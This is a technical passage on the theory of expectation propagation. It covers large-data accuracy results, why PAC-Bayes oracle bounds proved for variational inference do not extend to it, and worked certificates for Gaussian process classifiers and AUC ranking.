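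*Expectation-propagation for Bayesian empirical likelihood inference* (Ng, Yu and Bondell, 2025) extends the large-data theory to posteriors that use an empirical likelihood instead of an ordinary one. An empirical likelihood puts a weight on each observation, requires the weighted data to satisfy conditions that involve θ, and is the largest possible product of the weights. The posterior is zero at any θ for which no weights satisfy the conditions, and the region where it is positive can have an irregular shape that depends on the data.

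VI has a problem when the posterior gives zero probability to some region of θ. A Gaussian q gives every region some probability, so KL(q‖posterior) is infinite. EP avoids this problem because its KL divergences have q as the second argument and stay finite.

Ng and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the posterior becomes smooth throughout a bounded parameter space. They use this to show that a round of EP is close to a Newton step, that EP started near the Laplace approximation matches it closely after two rounds, and that the total variation distance between EP's Gaussian and the posterior tends to zero. The condition on the starting point is strict, so their algorithm begins with several rounds that use Laplace approximations of the hybrids. It also uses damping because the early updates are noisy.

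The table gives the time, in seconds, that each method took to produce samples that a statistical test could not distinguish from those of a very long Monte Carlo run.

| Task | EP | Variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variables regression | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.3 |
| Quantile regression | 18.1 | 4.5 | 27.1 |
| Generalised estimating equations | 34.9 | not reached | 122.1 |

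EP was faster than Monte Carlo on all three tasks. VI was four times as fast as EP on the second task but never reached the required accuracy on the third. On the first task, the posterior was nearly Gaussian, and EP and VI both started from a Laplace approximation that was already accurate enough.

### Variances in mixture models

EP may have trouble with mixtures, as the example with three fixed points suggests, but it can also do better on them than VI. *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems* (Hjort and Titterington, 2010) compares the variances that the two methods give when there are many observations. The manuscript did not appear online until February 2026.

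In one of their examples, each observation comes with equal probability from a Gaussian with mean μ or one with mean −μ, both with variance 1. VI treats the unknown origin of each observation as independent of μ, so each observation adds 1 to the precision for μ, as if its origin were known. The correct amount is smaller because some observations could easily have come from either Gaussian. At μ = 1 it averages 0.73, so VI's intervals are 14 per cent too narrow. At μ = 0.5 the Gaussians overlap more and it averages 0.34, so VI's intervals are 41 per cent too narrow. Moment matching adds the correct amount in both cases.

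Hjort and Titterington reach the same conclusion for the clutter problem and for a mixture of two known distributions with an unknown mixing weight. The conclusion fails for mixtures of three or more known distributions. The standard approximating family for J mixing weights is the Dirichlet, whose J parameters are too few to match all the means, variances and covariances. As a result, q is somewhat too narrow, though less so than with VI.

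They describe their treatment as not fully rigorous, and it analyses a single pass through the data, whereas EP makes repeated passes. The clutter and two-Gaussian results also depend on the estimate of μ converging to the true value. They rely on a general theory of recursive estimates for this convergence.

### Accuracy and risk

None of these theorems bounds the risk of q on new data. Dehaene and Barthelmé end their paper on error bounds by saying that bounds on EP's prediction error would be very useful for machine learning but remain to be proved. The later papers address convergence, sampling noise and variances instead.

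For a loss between 0 and 1, the risk of q differs from that of the exact posterior by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. The large-data theorem therefore implies that EP has a fixed point whose risk approaches that of the exact posterior, whether that risk is low or high.

The first section's example of a recording fault satisfies the conditions of the theorem. The inputs take only the values 1 and −10, the expected log loss has a single minimum, and the theorem allows the model to be wrong. EP therefore has a fixed point that gets closer to the exact posterior as the data accumulate, but this fixed point misclassifies 80 per cent of new cases.

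## Why the variational proof does not carry over to expectation propagation

The oracle bound for variational inference (VI) relies on VI returning a distribution that minimizes J(ρ) = r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ over its family. The Gaussian returned by expectation propagation (EP) need not minimize J. It can still have a certificate after training, like any other q, but EP lacks a guarantee that can be proved before the data arrive.

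EP does not minimise J, and it measures divergence in the opposite direction from the one that raises the bound. The theorem on EP's accuracy does not cover the losses that PAC-Bayes bounds usually assume. PAC-Bayes also often calls for a smaller λ than Bayes' rule does, and a smaller λ makes EP less accurate.

### EP minimises no PAC-Bayes bound

VI's objective J gives a lower bound on Z, the normalising constant of the Gibbs posterior G, because the identity for J implies that exp(−λJ(q)) ≤ Z for every q. EP also estimates Z. It scales each replacement gᵢ so that the cavity times gᵢ has the same total mass as the cavity times the true site, then integrates the product of the prior and all the replacements. With a Gaussian prior and one site, this estimate is exact, but with two sites it can be larger or smaller than Z.

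Take a classifier with one weight θ that predicts +1 when θ is positive, and give θ a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. There are two training examples, both with x = 1, and λ = 2 log 2, so each error halves the weight of θ in the Gibbs posterior. If both labels are +1, positive values of θ keep their full weight and negative ones keep a quarter, so the normalizing constant Z is 0.625. Solving EP's fixed-point equations gives an estimate of 0.606 for Z, which is too low. If the labels disagree, every θ makes exactly one error and Z = 0.5, but EP's estimate is 0.522, which is too high.

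In the second case the Gibbs posterior equals the prior, and EP finds it exactly, but its estimate of Z is still 4 per cent too high. Using this estimate in place of Z in the bound would give −(1/λ) log 0.522 = 0.469, which is below 0.5, the smallest value J can take here.

EP has its own objective, which *Fast Convergent Algorithms for Expectation Propagation Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2010) writes as a function of the replacements' parameters. But EP's fixed points need not be minima of that function, so reaching a fixed point does not show how q compares with any other ρ.

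The proof does not depend on which objective EP optimizes, however. The oracle bound for an arbitrary q depends on the algorithm only through the term KL(q‖G)/λ, so extending the proof to EP would require proving an upper bound on KL(q‖G) for the q that EP returns.

### The divergence runs the other way

KL(q‖G) is the reverse KL, whereas EP's updates minimise forward divergences, from a hybrid distribution to q. The two can differ greatly. For example, if G is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −10 and +10, the Gaussian with the same mean and variance has mean 0 and variance 101. The forward KL from G to this Gaussian is the Gaussian's entropy minus G's, which is ½ log 101 − log 2 ≈ 1.6 nats.

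The reverse KL depends on the average of −log G under the wide Gaussian. Near either peak, −log G grows as half the squared distance from it, and ½(|θ| − 10)² averages 20.3 under the wide Gaussian. Adding log 2 and subtracting both ½ log 101 and ½ gives a reverse KL of 18.2 nats.

| Approximation | Forward KL(G‖q) | Reverse KL(q‖G) | Charge at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 101 | 1.6 nats | 18.2 nats | 0.018 |
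| Mean 10, variance 1 | 99.3 nats | 0.7 nats | 0.0007 |

The wide Gaussian puts most of its probability between the peaks or beyond them, on weights that fit the training data worse than those at the peaks. More data do not fix this. If λ rises from 1,000 to 100,000 and the peaks stay where they are, each becomes ten times narrower, so they are 100 of their own standard deviations from the centre. The reverse KL rises to about 2,017 nats, and the reverse KL divided by λ rises from 0.018 to 0.020. For the Gaussian on one peak, that ratio falls to 0.000007.

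EP returns the wide Gaussian when there is only one site, but with many sites it may settle on a single peak. In the mixture example with three fixed points from Dehaene and Barthelmé, each of the two local ones had the exact mean and covariance of the posterior restricted to its side of the symmetry, so its bound should exceed that of the exact posterior by about log 2/λ. A guarantee would have to hold for all three fixed points or specify the starting point.

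No proof can show that replacing G with q raises J by at most the forward KL divided by λ, because this is false in general. For example, let q draw from G with probability 0.99 and, with probability 0.01, from a distribution over weights that do no better than guessing. The forward KL is then at most −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats, so at λ = 1,000 the bound would be about 0.00001. But if G has a training error of 0.045 and is 35 nats from the prior, J rises by about 0.004, some 400 times as much. For losses between 0 and 1, the forward KL does bound the difference in risk by √(KL(G‖q)/2), but this bound is not divided by λ.

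*α-Variational Inference with Statistical Guarantees* (2017) explains that the reverse KL suits risk bounds because it heavily penalises probability in the tails. This forces q to concentrate around the truth at the best rate, even if its shape there is quite wrong. It also means that PAC-Bayes bounds barely reflect what EP does best. In the symmetric mixture that Hjort and Titterington studied, VI's intervals were 41 per cent too narrow when μ was 0.5, and moment matching corrected them. For a Gaussian posterior, an error of that size adds 0.21 nats to the reverse KL, which raises the bound by only 0.0002 at λ = 1,000.

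The same conflict appears with discrete unknowns. *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026) considers approximations that include or exclude each variable independently. It proves that the forward KL is smallest when each variable's inclusion probability matches the posterior's, however strongly the variables depend on one another. If two variables are nearly identical, the posterior might include exactly one of them with probability 0.99, each equally often. Matching then gives each variable an inclusion probability of one half, so half the time q wrongly includes both variables or neither. This q has a reverse KL of 1.6 nats, compared with 0.7 for a q that nearly always includes only the first variable.

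### When the two directions agree

If two distributions are close enough, the direction hardly matters. For two Gaussians with the same mean and variances that differ by 10 per cent, the two divergences are 0.0023 and 0.0022 nats. If one variance is double the other, they are 0.15 and 0.10. Dehaene and Barthelmé write the excess forward KL of EP, over that of the best Gaussian, as

¼ (relative error in the variance)² + (error in the mean)²/(2 × variance),

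which is itself an approximate divergence between two Gaussians and so holds in both directions.

That leaves the non-Gaussian shape of G, which can make the reverse KL large even when G is close to a Gaussian in another measure. For example, a posterior that equals a Gaussian up to five standard deviations from the mean and is zero beyond has a total variation distance from that Gaussian of less than one in a million, but the reverse KL is infinite. The large-data theorem gives its result in total variation, so it does not bound the reverse KL.

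The assumptions behind the error bounds are stronger, and they do give one. As before, let ψ = −log G up to a constant, let every site have curvature at least κ, and let its third and fourth derivatives be at most K₃ and K₄. There is one unknown. The curvature of ψ is then at least nκ, and a standard result, the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, gives

KL(q‖G) ≤ (1/(2nκ)) × average under q of (ψ′(θ) − (θ − m)/v)²,

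where m and v are EP's mean and variance. The bracket compares the slopes of −log G and −log q. Expanding ψ′ around m splits it into three parts:

- ψ′(m), which is at most K₃/(2κ) by the cancellation argument in the previous section;
- (ψ″(m) − 1/v)(θ − m), whose typical size shrinks like 1/√n, because the error bounds keep the first factor from growing with n;
- a remainder of at most (nK₃/2)(θ − m)², whose root mean square is at most (√3/2)K₃/κ, because v is at most 1/(nκ).

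Together they have a root mean square of about 1.37 K₃/κ when n is large, so

KL(q‖G) ≤ about 0.93 K₃²/(nκ³).

With κ = K₃ = K₄ = 0.1, the upper limit is 0.12 nats for 100 sites, including the part that shrinks, and 0.001 nats for 10,000 sites. The direction of the divergence is therefore not a real obstacle within the scope of the theorem.

### Losses that one theorem needs and the other forbids

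That scope is narrow. In a Gibbs posterior, site i is exp(−(λ/n)ℓᵢ(θ)), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, so the theorem requires each loss to have a curvature of at least some c > 0 everywhere. The simplest PAC-Bayes bounds require each loss to lie between 0 and 1. No loss on the whole line can do both. A curvature of at least c implies

ℓ(θ) + ℓ(−θ) − 2ℓ(0) ≥ cθ²,

and the left-hand side is at most 2 for a loss between 0 and 1. With c = 0.1 the inequality fails beyond |θ| = 4.5. Even plain convexity is too much to ask, since a bounded convex function on the whole line is constant.

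The 0-1 loss is worse because its site jumps between 1 and exp(−λ/n). A jump between two positive values is not log-concave, unlike a jump from 0 to 1, which rules out errors altogether. EP can then produce replacements with negative precision. In the example where an error halves the weight, suppose the cavity has variance 1 and its mean is one standard deviation on the wrong side of the boundary. The hybrid has a variance of 1.17, so the replacement has a precision of −0.14. The site is also flat everywhere except at the jump, so it has no useful derivatives.

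The large-data theorem is better suited to smooth bounded losses, such as the probability that a logistic model gives to the wrong label, because it does not require log-concave sites. With bounded inputs, the derivatives of this loss satisfy Dehaene and Barthelmé's conditions on the sites, and their appendix relaxes these to sites that are no larger than 1 and smooth near the point of interest. But the theorem covers only one fixed point, and its result is in total variation.

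Another way out is to keep a convex loss and drop the upper limit on it. Alquier and colleagues do not require a bounded loss in their general theorem. They assume a limit on the average of exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))) over both training sets and the prior, which a prior with light tails can provide. For logistic regression, the calculation is short. If no input vector is longer than B, the log loss of a given θ varies between examples by at most B|θ|, so Hoeffding's lemma limits the average over training sets to exp(λ²B²|θ|²/(8n)). Averaging over a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ in each of d directions gives a log of at most

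Ψ = −(d/2) log(1 − λ²B²σ²/(4n)),

provided that λBσ < 2√n. With λ = √n and Bσ = 1, this is 0.14 nats for one weight and 3.6 nats for 25, and it takes the place of λ²/(8n) in the proof of the linear bound. With λ = n = 10,000, the prior would need Bσ < 0.02.

The logistic loss is convex, but its curvature vanishes far from the boundary. Adding (c/2)|θ|² to the loss on every example restores the curvature. This term cancels in R(θ) − r(θ), so Ψ does not change. With one weight, the loss now meets the conditions of both theorems. However, the guarantee then applies to the penalised loss. With c = 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 nats for a weight of length 1 and 0.45 for one of length 3. Reducing c to 0.01 cuts these penalties by a factor of ten but multiplies the limit on KL(q‖G) by a thousand, because the limit depends on the cube of κ.

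The hinge loss made J convex for VI, but it is less suitable here because it has a corner and no curvature elsewhere. Any convex surrogate also bounds the 0-1 risk only indirectly.

### EP's accuracy depends on λ, not n

Under Bayes' rule λ equals n, so the theorem's constants do not change with the sample size. For a general λ, each site's curvature and derivatives are multiplied by λ/n. Write c for the smallest curvature of the loss and C₃ for the largest third derivative, so that κ = (λ/n)c and K₃ = (λ/n)C₃. The limit on the distance between EP's mean and the peak of the posterior becomes

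K₃/(2nκ²) = C₃/(2λc²),

and the limit on KL(q‖G) becomes about 0.93 C₃²/(λc³). The sample size has dropped out. With λ = √n, EP on 10,000 examples has the same error limits as ordinary Bayesian EP on 100.

The table uses n = 10,000 and sets c, C₃ and the largest fourth derivative each to 0.1. For comparison, the last column shows the bound's KL(q‖π)/λ term when KL(q‖π) is 50 nats.

| λ | Distance of EP's mean from the peak | KL(q‖G) | Charge, KL(q‖G)/λ | KL(q‖π)/λ |
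|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.0012 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0.005 |

Even at λ = 100, the extra term is much smaller than the penalty for moving away from the prior. It decreases as 1/λ², so at λ = √n it is of order 1/n, while the bound decreases only as 1/√n. Temperature makes EP less accurate, but not enough to spoil an oracle bound derived through the reverse KL.

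A proof that goes through total variation gives a weaker bound when λ is smaller than n. Rescaling the large-data theorem gives a total variation distance of order 1/√λ instead of 1/√n. At λ = √n this is n^(−1/4), which for 10,000 examples is 0.1 instead of 0.01, before any constants. Total variation limits the difference in risk directly, so this term would dominate the bound.

The scaling also agrees with a remark by Dehaene and Barthelmé about raising a fixed distribution to the power λ. As λ increases, the distribution's curvature and higher derivatives grow together, so the region around the peak where Dehaene and Barthelmé locate a fixed point, measured in EP's precisions and shifts, does not grow. The limits in the table are too pessimistic for small λ. As λ goes to zero, they would grow without bound, but the Gibbs posterior approaches the prior, so EP's error vanishes if the prior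 is Gaussian.

A tempered posterior, with log loss and λ = αn for a fixed α below 1, avoids most of the conflict because its guarantee does not require an upper limit on the loss. *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) gives such a guarantee for any distribution chosen after seeing the data, including EP's. The guarantee holds on average over training sets, and Alquier says bounds of this kind are no longer "probably approximately correct" in the proper sense.

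Because that bound holds for every prior, the analysis can use whichever prior makes it smallest, even if EP used another. With that prior, the average KL divergence is the mutual information between the training set and a θ drawn from q. Suppose the model is correct and regular, with 25 weights and α = ½, and EP's Gaussian is accurate. The variance of its mean across training sets is then half the variance of q, so the mutual information is about (25/2) log 1.5 ≈ 5 nats. The guarantee also contains the training loss of q relative to the true parameter, and bounding that in advance again requires a theorem about EP's accuracy.

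### Bounds with Rényi and f-divergences

Since the change-of-measure step is where the KL divergence enters, one might look for a different step that suits EP better. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 between q and π is

D_α(q‖π) = (1/(α − 1)) log(average under π of (q/π)^α).

It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and is otherwise at least as large. Bégin and colleagues built PAC-Bayes bounds on it in 2016. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) restates their inequality, with a proof. For any non-negative function φ of θ,

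(α/(α − 1)) log(average of φ under q) ≤ D_α(q‖π) + log(average of φ^(α/(α−1)) under π).

The proof rewrites the average of φ under q as the average of (q/π)φ under π, then applies Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product using averages of powers of its factors.

Setting φ = exp(((α − 1)/α) n kl(r(θ)‖R(θ))) turns the last term into the one that Maurer bounded, which gives the binary-kl bound with D_α in place of KL. In the worked example with Gaussian π and q, the KL divergence is about 50 nats and D₂ is 53.5, so the bound on the risk rises only from 0.077 to 0.078. The new inequality also applies to individual draws from q, as well as to their average. On the same event of probability 0.95, 99 per cent of the weight vectors drawn from q satisfy kl(r(θ)‖R(θ)) ≤ 0.0071, so any of them with a training error of 0.05 has a risk of at most 0.080.

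This bound is easy to evaluate for EP's output, because q and π are both Gaussian and D_α therefore has a closed form. It is finite as long as q's variance in every direction is less than α/(α − 1) times the prior's. This holds when the sites are log-concave, because their Gaussian replacements never have negative precision. But the result is again a certificate, and an oracle version would require showing that EP nearly minimises r(q) + D_α(q‖π)/λ, which is no easier than showing that it nearly minimises J.

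Other choices of φ allow losses with heavy tails. With α = 2 and φ = |R(θ) − r(θ)|, the proof needs only the variance of the loss. For a loss between 0 and 1 it gives

R(q) ≤ r(q) + √((1 + χ²(q‖π))/(4nδ)),

where 1 + χ² = exp(D₂). The divergence is no longer inside a logarithm, and the consequences are severe. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, keeping the added term below 0.1 requires D₂ to be less than 3 nats. At 53.5 nats the bound is about 10¹⁰. Alquier and Guedj took this general route in 2018, for observations that may be dependent and heavy-tailed.

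*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) derives PAC-Bayes bounds for the Rényi, Hellinger and chi-squared divergences from the data-processing inequality, the fact that processing two random objects in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. In these bounds, the divergence multiplies the probability of a bad event. With α = 2 and 53.5 nats, a set of weights with prior probability 10⁻³⁰ has probability at most 0.0004 under q, while a set with prior probability 10⁻²⁰ could have any probability. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) uses a power divergence, a relative of chi-squared, and covers sub-Gaussian losses, which may be unbounded, so it would suit the convex losses that EP's theorem needs.

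The f-divergences include all of these except the Rényi divergence, which is a function of one. For a convex function f, D_f(q‖π) is the average of f(q/π) under π. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) gives the corresponding change of measure, which holds for every function g:

average of g under q ≤ D_f(q‖π) + average of f*(g) under π,

where f*(u) is the largest value of ut − f(t) over t. With f(t) = t log t, the divergence is the usual KL(q‖π). With f(t) = −log t it is KL(π‖q), the forward direction, which looks like what EP needs.

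Using the forward divergence KL(π‖q) as the penalty does not give a useful bound. This divergence corresponds to f(t) = −log t, for which f*(u) is infinite unless u is negative, so g cannot be λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) with a large λ. Even with the best shift and scaling of g, the divergence adds 1 − exp(−KL(π‖q)) to the bound on the gap, and this term is not divided by a large λ. In the Gaussian worked example, KL(π‖q) is about 1,630 nats, so the term is almost exactly 1. A bound with this penalty can therefore give a useful guarantee only when q is very close to the prior.

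*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* also shows that any f-divergence can be measured between distributions over the functions the weights compute, instead of over the weights, without loosening the bound. Suppose the peaks at −10 and +10 are mirror images that give the same predictor. The divergence from G then falls from log 2 to zero for the Gaussian on one peak, but stays at 18.2 nats for the wide Gaussian.

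### Generalised variational inference

With a divergence D other than the KL, the two ways of describing VI become different methods, which Chérief-Abdellatif calls generalised variational inference and discrepancy variational inference:

- generalised VI minimises r(q) + D(q‖π)/λ;
- discrepancy VI minimises D(q‖G).

Generalised VI keeps the inequality that the oracle proof relies on. If a PAC-Bayes bound with penalty D(q‖π)/λ holds, its minimiser attains a bound value no larger than that of any ρ in the family. The rest of the proof then works as long as some ρ has both low risk and a small D(ρ‖π).

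EP cannot easily approximate the distribution that minimises the bound with the chi-squared divergence. EP works on the Gibbs posterior because the exponential turns the average loss into a product with one factor per example, and EP approximates these factors one at a time. With the chi-squared divergence, the minimiser over all distributions is proportional to π(θ) max(a − r(θ), 0), where r(θ) is the training error and the constant a makes the total probability one. This weight falls linearly with the training error until it reaches zero, so it does not split into one factor per example for EP to approximate.

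The two minimisers also behave differently. In the earlier example of 100 classifiers, one has a training error of 0.05 and the rest 0.06. At λ = 1,000, the Gibbs posterior gives the best classifier 99.6 per cent of the probability, while the chi-squared version gives it 6 per cent. Alquier studied such non-exponential weights in 2021 for sequential prediction, where they allow unbounded losses but give weaker bounds in some cases.

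Discrepancy VI is closer to EP. With a single site, EP is discrepancy VI with the forward KL, and with many sites it minimises a series of local versions of that divergence. A proof would need to bound KL(q‖G) by the chosen discrepancy. A Rényi divergence D_α(q‖G) of order above 1 gives such a bound, since it is never smaller than the KL divergence. The forward KL does not bound KL(q‖G) in general, as the two-peak example shows. Chérief-Abdellatif lists the effect of the discrepancy on the rate of convergence as an open question, and says that alternative divergences still need a PAC-Bayes theory.

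As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a theorem that connects PAC-Bayes and EP. Recent work addresses one or the other. Chérief-Abdellatif's survey of November 2025 covers VI, and Ng and colleagues prove that EP's iterates, once close enough to the estimate, never move further away from it, but they do not bound the risk. The missing result is an upper bound on KL(q‖G) for EP's fixed points when the posterior and the hybrids are log-concave but the individual sites have no minimum curvature, as in logistic regression without the added penalty.

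## Guarantees that an expectation propagation posterior can have

A PAC-Bayes bound can certify an EP posterior without any theory of EP, because the bound holds for every q. EP returns a Gaussian q, so its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior has a closed form. Proving a guarantee before seeing the data is harder, because it requires a limit on how far q can be from the Gibbs posterior.

### A certificate worked through

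Suppose a linear classifier has 10 weights, and the prior π gives each weight mean 0 and variance 1. EP runs on 10,000 training examples and returns a Gaussian with variance 0.01 for each weight and a mean vector m with |m|² = 9. The formula for two Gaussians gives

KL(q‖π) = ½ (9 + 10 × 0.01 − 10 − 10 log 0.01) ≈ 22.6 nats.

The mean contributes 4.5 nats, and the narrowing of the ten weights contributes 18.1. Suppose the average training error under q, which the analyst can compute exactly for a linear classifier, is 0.08. With δ = 0.05, log(2√n/δ) is 8.3, so the numerator of the bound is 22.6 + 8.3 = 30.9. The square-root form limits the risk to 0.08 + √(30.9/20,000) ≈ 0.119, and the binary-kl form limits it to 0.103.

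The calculation uses only m, the variances and the training error, so the bound is valid whether or not EP has converged. Suppose the analyst stops EP early, when the variances are 0.02, |m|² is 6 and the training error is 0.10. The KL divergence is then 17.7 nats, and the binary-kl form gives a worse bound, 0.123. Noise in the moment estimates, oscillation and a poor fixed point can raise the bound but not invalidate it. The calculation fails only if EP returns a negative precision in some direction, since q is then not a probability distribution.

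### One bound for EP, Laplace and VI

Because the bound covers all q at once, an analyst can compute certificates for EP, the Laplace approximation and VI from the same data and keep the smallest without correcting the bound, as long as all three use the same prior. Suppose VI returns the same mean as EP but variances of 0.008, and its training error is 0.079. Its KL divergence is 23.7 nats and its certificate is 0.102, against 0.103 for EP. The certificates are nearly equal, although VI's intervals for the weights are 11 per cent narrower.

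EP can have a smaller certificate than VI if VI stops at a poor local minimum, or if VI uses a mean-field family and EP uses a full covariance matrix.

*Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking* (2022) compares three predictors of how often a random simulation, such as a model of an epidemic, will have a stated property for given parameter values. Two are Gaussian processes (probability distributions over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian), one fitted by EP and the other by VI. The third is a Bayesian neural network fitted by VI. The paper plots a PAC-Bayes bound for each predictor for 500 parameter settings of the epidemic model, and these bounds are typically much wider than conformal ones.

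The calculation has two errors. First, it uses the λ that minimises the linear form for the q already obtained, but λ has to be chosen in advance. Switching to the square-root form would fix this but add log(2√500) ≈ 3.8 nats to the numerator. Second, the Gaussian process priors are tuned on the training data, and the paper does not correct for that.

### Certificates for Gaussian process classifiers

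The first guarantees of this kind came soon after EP. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, applied the binary-kl form to classifiers that approximate an intractable posterior with a Gaussian one. Seeger shows that, although a Gaussian process has infinitely many degrees of freedom, the KL divergence between the approximate posterior and the prior equals the divergence between two n-dimensional Gaussians, which has a closed form. This holds because the two processes differ only through the function's values at the n training inputs.

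He tested the Laplace approximation and a sparse relative of EP, which also works by repeated moment matching, on the task of telling handwritten twos from threes. The sparse method gives a non-zero replacement to only a tenth of the training examples, most of which it chooses greedily using a score. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data, with δ = 0.01.

| Training examples | Method | Training error | Test error | Certificate | Total computing time |
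|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Laplace | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.076 | 762 minutes |
| 5,000 | Sparse moment matching | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.067 | 16 minutes |
| 9,000 | Laplace | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.071 | 3,618 minutes |
| 9,000 | Sparse moment matching | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 82 minutes |

Calculating the KL divergence from the prior using the last two rows gives about 254 nats for Laplace and 209 nats for the sparse method. The sparse method therefore had both a lower training error and a smaller penalty. This differs slightly from the comparison described above, because each method had its own prior.

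These certificates are for the randomised predictor. With 9,000 examples, the sparse method's averaged predictor had a test error of 0.004, but its certificate is 0.100, twice the randomised one. For comparison, Seeger used a different kind of guarantee, based on how few training examples the classifier keeps, which was 0.304. A held-out test set gives a tighter guarantee here too, since the 1,000 test digits would limit the randomised predictor's risk to about 0.025.

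### Settings that affect the prior and settings that don't

Seeger chose the parameters of his priors on separate data, 1,000 digits for training and 1,000 for validation, because the theorem requires a prior that does not depend on the certified sample. Many EP users instead tune the prior on the training data by maximising EP's estimate of the evidence, and a certificate has to account for this dependence.

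The inverse temperature λ that EP uses affects q but not π, and the square-root and binary-kl forms of the bound contain no λ. An analyst can therefore choose λ by cross-validation on the training data without adding a penalty to the bound. The same is true of the damping, the number of passes and the starting point.

The prior in the certificate can also differ from the one EP used. The analyst can let EP tune its own prior and then measure the KL divergence from a π fixed in advance. In the worked example, the best prior variance in hindsight is 0.91, which would lower the KL divergence by only 0.02 nats. A fixed variance of 10 would have raised it to 30.0 nats.

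A list of candidate variances protects against such a bad guess. With 20 candidates, each e times the previous one, the union bound adds log 20 = 3.0 nats. Using the candidate nearest to the best value, instead of the best value itself, adds at most another 0.7 nats if the list covers the right range. Together they raise the binary-kl limit by less than 0.002. An analyst who doesn't want to limit the list can follow Pitas and give candidate number j a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²). These probabilities add up to at most δ however long the list is, and the tenth candidate adds 5.1 nats.

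To get a small certificate, one can also minimise the bound directly. Reeb, Doerr and colleagues (2018) did this for regression, instead of maximising the evidence, in *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds*. Their guarantees were significantly better than those of other common Gaussian process methods on several benchmark data sets.

### Ranking with a Gibbs posterior and EP

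Ridgway, Alquier and colleagues (2014) combined PAC-Bayes theory with EP in *PAC-Bayesian AUC classification and scoring*. Their aim was to score cases so that positive ones, such as people with diabetes, rank above negative ones. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

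The risk here is the probability that a score puts two random cases in the wrong order, counting pairs with equal labels as correct. The empirical risk is the fraction of training pairs in the wrong order.

Each case belongs to many pairs, so the pairs are not independent and Hoeffding's lemma doesn't apply directly. The proof rewrites the average over all pairs as an average over every way of dividing the cases into n/2 separate pairs. The pairs within one division are independent, so the lemma applies to them, and Jensen's inequality extends the result to the average over divisions. The resulting bound for ranking is therefore like a bound for classification with n/2 examples.

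Ridgway and colleagues prove three theorems about the risk of the Gibbs posterior:

- With a Gaussian prior, no margin condition and λ proportional to √(dn log n), its risk exceeds that of the best linear score by at most a constant times √(d log(n)/n).
- With a margin condition and λ proportional to n, the rate improves to d log(n)/n. The risk is then compared with the best score of any kind, and the bound includes twice the gap between that score and the best linear one.
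- With a spike-and-slab prior, which expects most weights to be almost zero, s log(nd)/n replaces d log(n)/n, where s is the number of weights that matter. With 180 inputs, 3,000 examples and s = 10, this reduces the numerator from about 1,440 to 132.

These are oracle bounds with large or unspecified constants. For 532 people and a ρ 10 nats from the prior, the lemma behind the theorem without a margin condition bounds the excess risk by 1.8, although a risk can't exceed 1. With a million people, the bound is 0.042.

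### The EP implementation and its results

The Gibbs posterior for ranking has one site for each pair of a positive and a negative case. The site is 1 when θ orders the pair correctly and exp(−λ/(n₊n₋)) when it doesn't, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. The diabetes data have about 63,000 such pairs.

Under the cavity distribution, θ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) is Gaussian, and the site lowers the density on one side of zero, so the hybrid's mean and variance have exact formulas. Ridgway and colleagues update all the sites in parallel and use damping when some sites are difficult.

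Tuning also takes little computation with EP. Its estimate of Z helps in choosing the prior variance. λ is chosen by cross-validation, and leaving one person out only requires dropping the approximate factors for that person's pairs, without running EP again.

In a check on the diabetes data, EP gave nearly the same means and variances for individual weights as sequential Monte Carlo, although EP's variances were slightly too small. The remaining experiments used EP, and the table shows their results as AUC. "Logistic" is Bayesian logistic regression, and RankBoost is an established ranking algorithm.

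| Data set | Inputs | EP, linear score | EP, Gaussian process | Logistic | RankBoost | Time for linear EP (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima (diabetes) | 7 | 0.862 | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.06 |
| Credit | 60 | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.756 | 0.788 | 2 |
| DNA | 180 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.970 | 0.981 | 11 |
| SPECTF | 22 | 0.868 | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.25 |
| Colon | 2,000 | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.730 | 0.594 | 637 |
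| Glass | 10 | 0.984 | 0.963 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.23 |

The linear version had the best AUC on Credit and Glass and tied for best on DNA. Logistic regression was slightly better on Pima and SPECTF. On the Colon data, the Gaussian process did best and took 61 seconds instead of 637. But that data set has only 40 cases, so an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08, and most of the differences between methods there could be chance.

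### The gap between the theorems and the experiments

The three theorems apply to the exact Gibbs posterior, but the table reports results for its EP approximation. The paper does not bound the difference between their risks. The comparison with Monte Carlo makes a large difference unlikely on the diabetes data, but that data set has only seven inputs, and the comparison looks at one weight at a time. The theorems also assume particular values of λ and the prior variance, while the experiments tuned both on the data. Finally, the theorems average over all pairs of cases, but the algorithm averages only over pairs with different labels. On the diabetes data, the same λ is therefore about 2.2 times as strong in the algorithm as in the theorems.

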